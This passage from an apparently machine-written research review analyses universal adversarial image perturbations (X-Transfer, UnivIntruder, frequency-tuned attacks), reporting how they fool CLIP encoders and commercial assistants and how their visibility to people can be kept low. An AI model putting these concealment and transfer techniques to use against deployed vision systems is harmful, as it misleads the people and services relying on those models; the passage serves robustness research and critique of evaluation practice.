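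Many figures also include perturbation maps, which display δ without the photograph. These are often too faint to study in print at their true strength, so researchers amplify them. Li and colleagues multiplied the perturbations by five and raised sharpness and colour saturation by half. Multiplying by five turns a change of 16 steps into 80, and a ripple of 2 steps, which few people would notice in a photograph, into a clearly visible 10. Amplified maps help readers find motifs and repetition, but they can't show whether someone would notice the pattern in the finished image, because they leave out the photograph that might mask it. The figure caption in the 2026 paper gives no amplification factor, so readers can't judge the relative strength of the patterns from the maps.

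Lu and colleagues also interpret the same visual feature differently depending on whose attack produces it. They describe the perturbations from their own method as more structured and treat this as a sign of good transfer to new images, but they treat a recurring pattern in AnyAttack's perturbations as a sign of poor adaptability. Structure may help an attack succeed while making the image look less natural, so attack success and naturalness are separate questions, and the pattern alone doesn't settle either.

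Researchers also tend to favour their own images. Li and colleagues judged their own M-Attack less perceptible than AnyAttack and SSA-CWA. Two months later, Jia and colleagues wrote that M-Attack and AnyAttack introduced more noticeable noise than their own FOA-Attack. The 2026 paper then ranked its own method first. Each new attack may have looked better than the last, but the same claims would appear if every team preferred its own results. Blind ratings, as used in human experiments, remove this problem by hiding which method produced each image.

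A better figure for AnyAttack would be a grid with a randomly chosen source image for each row and a randomly chosen target for each column, with the clean photographs alongside. It would show the perturbed images at their true strength and amplify all the perturbation maps by the same stated factor. Readers could then look along each row for a texture that persists when the target changes. AnyAttack's design allows such a texture but does not guarantee it.

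## Tests on varied images: whether a fixed pattern still works and still hides

"Adapting to varied images" can mean that an attack still fools the model on pictures the attacker never used, or that it stays inconspicuous on them. A perturbation that never changes may do well on one and badly on the other. For a fixed δ and a collection of new images, researchers can measure two shares:

A = share of images on which the model gives the wrong reading

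H = share of images on which viewers miss the perturbation

The share of images on which the attack both works and goes unnoticed is at most the smaller of A and H, and at least A + H − 1, or zero if that is negative. If A is 80% and H is 60%, this share is between 40% and 60%. It is near the bottom of the range if the images that hide the pattern best are the ones on which the attack fails. Recent papers report A in detail and H much less often.

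### New images, models and tasks

*X-Transfer Attacks* has the broadest test of a single pattern, with nine unseen CLIP encoders and eight image collections. Its strongest perturbation, computed from ImageNet photographs, caused an average loss of 75.6%, which the table breaks down. The losses are relative, so a fall in accuracy from 80% to 20% counts as 75%.

| Collection | Content | Relative loss of accuracy (%) |
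|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Very small photographs, 100 classes | 97.8 |
| GTSRB | Traffic signs | 89.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Very small photographs, 10 classes | 87.6 |
| Food101 | Dishes | 80.1 |
| SUN397 | Scenes | 65.0 |
| Stanford Cars | Car models | 64.6 |
| ImageNet | Everyday objects and animals | 63.4 |
| STL10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 57.1 |

The attacker used only ImageNet photographs, yet the loss was larger on six of the other seven collections than on ImageNet, so unfamiliar subjects evidently did not hinder the attack.

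CIFAR-10 and STL10 share nine of their ten classes, but CIFAR-10 pictures are 32 pixels wide and STL10 pictures are 96. A CIFAR-10 picture enlarged to the encoder's 224 pixels is very blurry. It has little fine detail to interfere with the pattern, which may be why the loss was 30 points greater on CIFAR-10. If so, the pattern works best on smooth images, which also hide it least. The paper doesn't test this explanation, and the two collections differ in other ways.

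On some datasets, the image hardly affected the predicted label. With one such perturbation, a CLIP encoder labelled 99.2% of CIFAR-100 images "ray" and 87.6% of CIFAR-10 images "ship". On ImageNet, the most common label, "jay", accounted for only 18.0% of images.

The strongest pattern also lowered the scores of four image-and-text models from 2023, by 25% to 64% for captions and by 4% to 67% for answers to questions. The smallest and largest drops for questions occurred on the same VizWiz photographs, in two models with the same type of image encoder, MiniGPT-4 and BLIP2. The pattern's success therefore depends on the rest of the system as well as on the image. The attack had little effect on two CLIP encoders trained to resist perturbations, whose accuracy fell by 13.4% and 6.6%.

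Xu and Tang (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, tested UnivIntruder, a targeted attack that needs only one CLIP model, a public image collection and the class names. For the ImageNet test, they computed a pattern for the target "hen" on photographs from a larger collection, excluding ImageNet's standard 1,000 classes, and applied it to images given to 23 ordinary classifiers. Averaged over seven types of network, the classifiers labeled 69.7% of images "hen" at a budget of 32/255 and 30.4% at 16/255. On CIFAR-10, with a different target, the same reduction in budget lowered success less, from 96.3% to 71.1%.

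The choice of target mattered as much as the budget. At 32/255, a pattern targeting "Labrador retriever" succeeded on 23.0% of ImageNet photographs, a third of the rate for "hen". A low success rate on varied images may therefore reflect the choice of target rather than the images.

Xu and Tang also submitted 100 perturbed photographs to commercial models, again with "hen" as the target and a budget of 16/255. They counted an answer as a success if it named the target, whether or not it also named the original subject. The success rate was 80% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 64% for GPT-4 and 54% for GPT-4o. UnivIntruder reached only 17.9% on unseen images in the 2026 comparison by Lu and colleagues, which used 100 different target images and scored whole descriptions. Xu and Tang's use of a single, relatively easy target probably explains part of the gap.

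A third attack, from *One Perturbation is Enough* (Fang, Kong and colleagues, 2024), disrupts the match between images and captions. A generator turns one fixed random array into a perturbation. During training, the generator also receives each picture's caption, and the loss pushes the perturbed picture away from its own caption and towards unrelated ones. The finished attack is one image pattern at 12/255 and one replacement word for the caption.

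The attack's main test used new pictures from Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs, and asked models to find the right caption for each. A pattern computed on a model called ALBEF succeeded on 90.1% of pictures with ALBEF and on 20.5% to 62.1% with five other models. These rates include the effect of the word that the attack replaces in the caption. A captioning test comes closer to isolating the pattern, because a captioning model has no input caption to alter. In that test, a pattern computed on another model lowered BLIP's caption score by a third, from 133.3 to 88.9. *X-Transfer Attacks* also includes this attack's image pattern in its eight-collection test, where the best version caused an average loss of 51.6%, compared with 75.6% for the strongest X-Transfer pattern.

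Fang and colleagues found that their attack became much weaker at 4/255. They think a perturbation this small can't carry enough information to work on diverse images. Participants in the Notre Dame survey detected most perturbed images at about the same level, although those perturbations came from other attacks. If both results hold more widely, fixed patterns that work on varied images will often be visible.

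### What the patterns look like

None of the three papers settles whether the patterns repeat. Their main texts report no cosine similarity between patterns for different targets or models, and no autocorrelation within a pattern. The evidence on texture is the published pictures, the design of the attacks and the outputs of the attacked models.

*X-Transfer Attacks* prints the captions that four models gave to perturbed landscapes and city views. Several captions described a book or album cover with an invented title, which fits the text-like marks that the researchers noticed among the building-like shapes. Some captions still mentioned the river or city in the original photograph.

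Xu and Tang added the "hen" pattern to photographs of a pizza and a bread roll. GPT-4 described the pizza as chickens behind a wire fence, and Claude 3.5 described the roll as a hen in what appeared to be a wire cage. Neither model mentioned wire when describing the clean photograph. The pattern may contain a mesh-like texture, or the models may associate hens with coops. Measuring the pattern's autocorrelation would help distinguish these explanations.

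In 24% of cases, GPT-4o mentioned both subjects but described the hen as an unnatural transparent layer. GPT-4 did so in 10% of cases and Claude 3.5 in none. In these cases the attack changed the description, but the description also showed that something was wrong with the image.

The training procedure gives a reason to expect some repetition across the frame. At each step, the program slightly rotates, shifts and resizes the perturbed image, sometimes flips it, and blanks out three random rectangles. A pattern that relies on a single spot fails whenever a rectangle covers it, so a pattern that spreads its useful features across the image is more reliable. Without these transformations, the attack's success rate on ImageNet ResNet classifiers fell from 77.6% to 2.4%. The attack therefore depends heavily on the transformations, but this result doesn't show whether they make the texture more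 regular.

### Visibility on different images

UnivIntruder is the only one of the three attacks with a reported human test. Ten volunteers with expertise in adversarial robustness looked at 100 perturbed images, with budgets from 8/255 to 32/255 and randomly chosen targets. They named the subject of each image and classified the image as normal, abnormal or without a visible perturbation. At 16/255 they rated nearly all the images as normal, and judged the perturbation invisible in 64.5% of them. At 32/255 they could see most of the perturbations but called only 32.7% of the images abnormal. Their accuracy in naming the subject fell by less than 10%.

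Visibility and naturalness therefore diverged, as they can whenever viewers don't see the original image. At 16/255, about 65% of images hid the pattern, but the classifiers labeled only 30% of images "hen" in the separate ImageNet test. If both figures held for the same images, the attack would work unseen on at most 30% of them. At 32/255 it worked on about 70%, but people could usually see it. The small group of experts may have noticed more than ordinary viewers would, and the averages don't show which photographs hid the pattern.

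An image-specific attack offers a clue about the role of plain areas. Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *VIP*, tried to protect privacy by hiding a chosen object from image-and-text models. Their program changes the photograph so that the model's image encoder gives little weight to the patches that contain the object, and it stops once the model no longer reports the object. They compared two fixed L∞ limits with no limit at all, on photographs from ImageNet:

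| Model | Limit per value | Objects still detected (%) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2 | 20/255 | 30.8 | 0.938 | 0.039 |
| BLIP2 | 51/255 | 12.2 | 0.804 | 0.175 |
| BLIP2 | None | 6.1 | 0.893 | 0.097 |
| InstructBLIP | 20/255 | 39.6 | 0.937 | 0.039 |
| InstructBLIP | 51/255 | 7.9 | 0.638 | 0.387 |
| InstructBLIP | None | 10.5 | 0.864 | 0.127 |

On both models, images perturbed with no limit stayed closer to their originals than images perturbed with a limit of 51/255. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues suggest that different regions need different limits, and that a single large limit leads to visible changes in flat areas. Their example pictures show the perturbation more clearly on flat backgrounds than on textured ones, but the scores are averages over whole images, so they don't test this explanation region by region. The limit of 20/255 gave the best similarity scores of all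 and hid the fewest objects, so the finding applies only to a large fixed limit.

A universal perturbation can't adjust to such differences. Let Jᵢ(x) be the largest change that viewers would miss at value i of image x. An image-specific attack can respect this threshold everywhere:

|δᵢ| ≤ Jᵢ(x)

To stay hidden on every image, a universal perturbation has to respect the lowest threshold that occurs at each position:

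|δᵢ| ≤ minₓ Jᵢ(x)

In the masking model described earlier, the threshold was 3 steps for a smooth patch of mid-grey and 12.1 steps for a textured patch. In a large collection, almost every position will fall on a smooth mid-grey patch in some photograph. To stay hidden in every photograph, the universal attacker is therefore limited to 3 steps almost everywhere, even when the picture is full of gravel.

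Accepting some visible failures helps less than one might expect, because a single smooth area, such as clear sky, can expose the pattern. Suppose a photograph has ten patches, each with a 70% chance of being textured enough to hide a pattern of 12 steps. If the patches were independent, the pattern would be hidden in all ten in only 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, of photographs. Neighbouring patches tend to be alike, so the true share would be higher.

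### Limits for each frequency

The eye's sensitivity to fine and coarse detail is more predictable than the content of the next photograph, so a universal attack can use it. Deng and Karam (2020), in *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks*, applied this idea to natural images. They then adapted it to photographs of textures and materials in *Towards Imperceptible Universal Attacks on Texture Recognition* (2020), which describes the method in detail:

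1. A generator turns one fixed random array into values between −1 and 1.
2. The program treats these values as the strengths of 64 cosine waves in each block of 8 × 8 pixels, and multiplies each strength by a limit for that wave.
3. An inverse cosine transform converts the waves into pixel changes.
4. The program adds the result to a batch of photographs and adjusts the generator to increase the classifier's error.

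The basic limit for the wave with vertical and horizontal indices k₁ and k₂ is

t(k₁, k₂) = 255 · T(k₁, k₂) / [2 · c(k₁) · c(k₂) · (L_max − L_min)]

T is the smallest difference in light that a viewer can see for that wave, according to a model of human contrast sensitivity. L_max and L_min are the display's brightest and darkest levels. The scaling factor c is √(1/8) if the index is 0 and 0.5 otherwise. Suppose L_max is 100 units of light above L_min, T is 1 unit and neither index is 0. Then t is 255/50, or 5.1, so the wave can raise or lower a pixel by up to about 1.3 brightness steps.

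Deng and Karam multiply each limit by a factor that depends on the wave's frequency f:

λ(f) = λ_low · [1 − S(f)] + λ_high · S(f), where S(f) = 1/(1 + e^−(f − f_c))

The factor changes smoothly from λ_low for coarse waves to λ_high for fine ones, with f_c as the midpoint. They let fine waves exceed the visibility threshold because this made the attack more effective and, in their judgement, not much easier to see.

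To test the effect of the frequency limits, they compared the attack with GAP-tar, which uses the same type of generator and the same loss but an ordinary limit of 10/255 on the change to each pixel value. Both attacked four types of classifier on six collections of texture photographs. The table gives average fooling rates as percentages. The "other five" columns average the results for classifiers trained on the remaining collections.

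| Collection used for the attack | Pixel limit, same collection | Pixel limit, other five | Frequency limits, same collection | Frequency limits, other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINC | 94.4 | 52.9 | 94.0 | 56.4 |
| GTOS | 75.6 | 53.3 | 74.3 | 69.1 |
| DTD | 80.8 | 41.1 | 85.6 | 41.8 |
| 4DLF | 87.8 | 35.1 | 89.5 | 43.0 |
| FMD | 90.0 | 43.8 | 90.8 | 45.8 |
| KTH | 76.1 | 50.7 | 79.4 | 48.9 |

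The frequency limits usually raised attack success slightly, and any reduction was very small. Both attacks were much less successful on other collections, where the classifier was also different, but the size of the drop varied greatly. A frequency-tuned pattern computed on DTD, a collection of general textures, had a fooling rate of 81.7% on 4DLF, a set of material photographs, but only 9.3% on the ground surfaces in GTOS.

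There is less evidence on visibility. The main paper shows example images with scores from STSIM, a similarity measure designed for textures. The frequency-tuned attack scored highest in all but one example. In that example, Deng and Karam still judged it the least visible and argued that STSIM had missed colour distortions in the other images. The main text reports no ratings by independent viewers. The comparison also doesn't use a shared L∞ bound, because the frequency-tuned attack limits waves while the competing attack limits pixel values.

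Even well-chosen frequency limits are set for average viewing conditions rather than for a particular picture. The calculation assumes a fixed viewing distance, such as 60 cm, and a mid-grey background. A viewer who moves closer or enlarges the picture may see fine waves that would be invisible at the assumed distance. The limits also don't depend on the photograph's texture, so a wave has the same strength on a clear sky as on foliage.

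### Adjusting a shared pattern to each image

One way to add masking would be to keep a shared pattern u, with values between −1 and 1, and scale it by each image's own thresholds:

δᵢ(x) = uᵢ · min(ε, Jᵢ(x))

This would take only a quick calculation for each picture and no access to the attacked model. With an ε of 16 steps, a full-strength value would change a smooth mid-grey patch by 3 steps and a textured one by 12.1. If the model responded linearly, the pattern would keep 19% of its strength on a completely smooth mid-grey image and 76% on a textured one. The loss on plain pictures might be tolerable if they are also the easiest to attack, for which the CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence. A brief search found no published universal attack that does this, though one may exist.

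Xu and Tang adjusted the position of a pattern instead of its strength. In a test on photographs of 83 celebrities, their program found 68 landmarks on each face, such as points around the eyes and mouth, then shifted, rotated and stretched the shared pattern to line up with them. Success exceeded 90% when the attacker had four photographs of the target person. The experiment compared photographs with text as ways to specify the target, so it doesn't measure how much alignment helped. The adjustment leaves the pattern as strong on a smooth cheek as on hair.

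A generator that takes the source image as input can vary the whole perturbation from image to image. Xu and Tang compared their fixed pattern with CGNC, a generator of this kind, and with FFT, an attack that optimises a perturbation separately for each image. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet photographs that received the target label, averaged over seven types of classifier.

| Attack | Surrogate model | 16/255 | 32/255 |
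|---|---|---|---|
| UnivIntruder, fixed pattern | CLIP | 30.4 | 69.7 |
| CGNC, generator that receives the image | ImageNet ResNet-50 | 28.5 | 66.9 |
| CGNC, generator that receives the image | CLIP | 3.8 | 28.2 |
| FFT, optimised for each image | ImageNet ResNet-50 | 16.5 | 65.3 |
| FFT, optimised for each image | CLIP | 4.0 | 11.2 |

Tailoring the perturbation to each image did not make up for an unsuitable surrogate. CGNC roughly matched the fixed pattern when its surrogate was trained on ImageNet, like the classifiers under attack, but did far worse with CLIP as the surrogate. Against seven commercial services at 16/255, the fixed pattern succeeded on 69% of images on average, compared with 11% for CGNC and 13% for FFT. These results come from the UnivIntruder team's own tests, and the older attacks were not designed to use CLIP this way. The results still show that a fixed pattern can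 work on more new images than perturbations made for each image, if it transfers better between models.

CGNC had the best SSIM and PSNR of the seven attacks that Xu and Tang compared at 16/255. They think this is because it smooths its perturbations, which a universal attack could also do. UnivIntruder, which uses a fixed pattern, came fourth on SSIM and third on PSNR. Five of the other six attacks make a perturbation for each image, so UnivIntruder must have scored better than at least two of those five on SSIM and at least three on PSNR. The generator that Weng and colleagues tested also adapted to each image but did not hide its changes well.

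Adapting the perturbation to each image also takes time. The privacy attack by Brachemi Meftah and colleagues needed an average of 67 to 248 seconds per photograph, depending on the model. X-Transfer took 2.3 GPU-days to compute one pattern with a pool of 16 encoders, but adding that pattern to a picture then took almost no time. On similar hardware, the privacy attack could optimise roughly 800 to 3,000 photographs in 2.3 days. A trained generator falls between the two, since it requires a lot of computation up front and then a single pass for each new image.

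Researchers could test whether access to the source image helps a generator hide its changes by training the same generator with and without the image, using the same surrogate, budget and penalty for visible changes. Raters who don't know which version produced each image would then judge how visible the changes are on plain and textured photographs. Comparing success rates on the same photographs would show whether better concealment makes the attack less effective.
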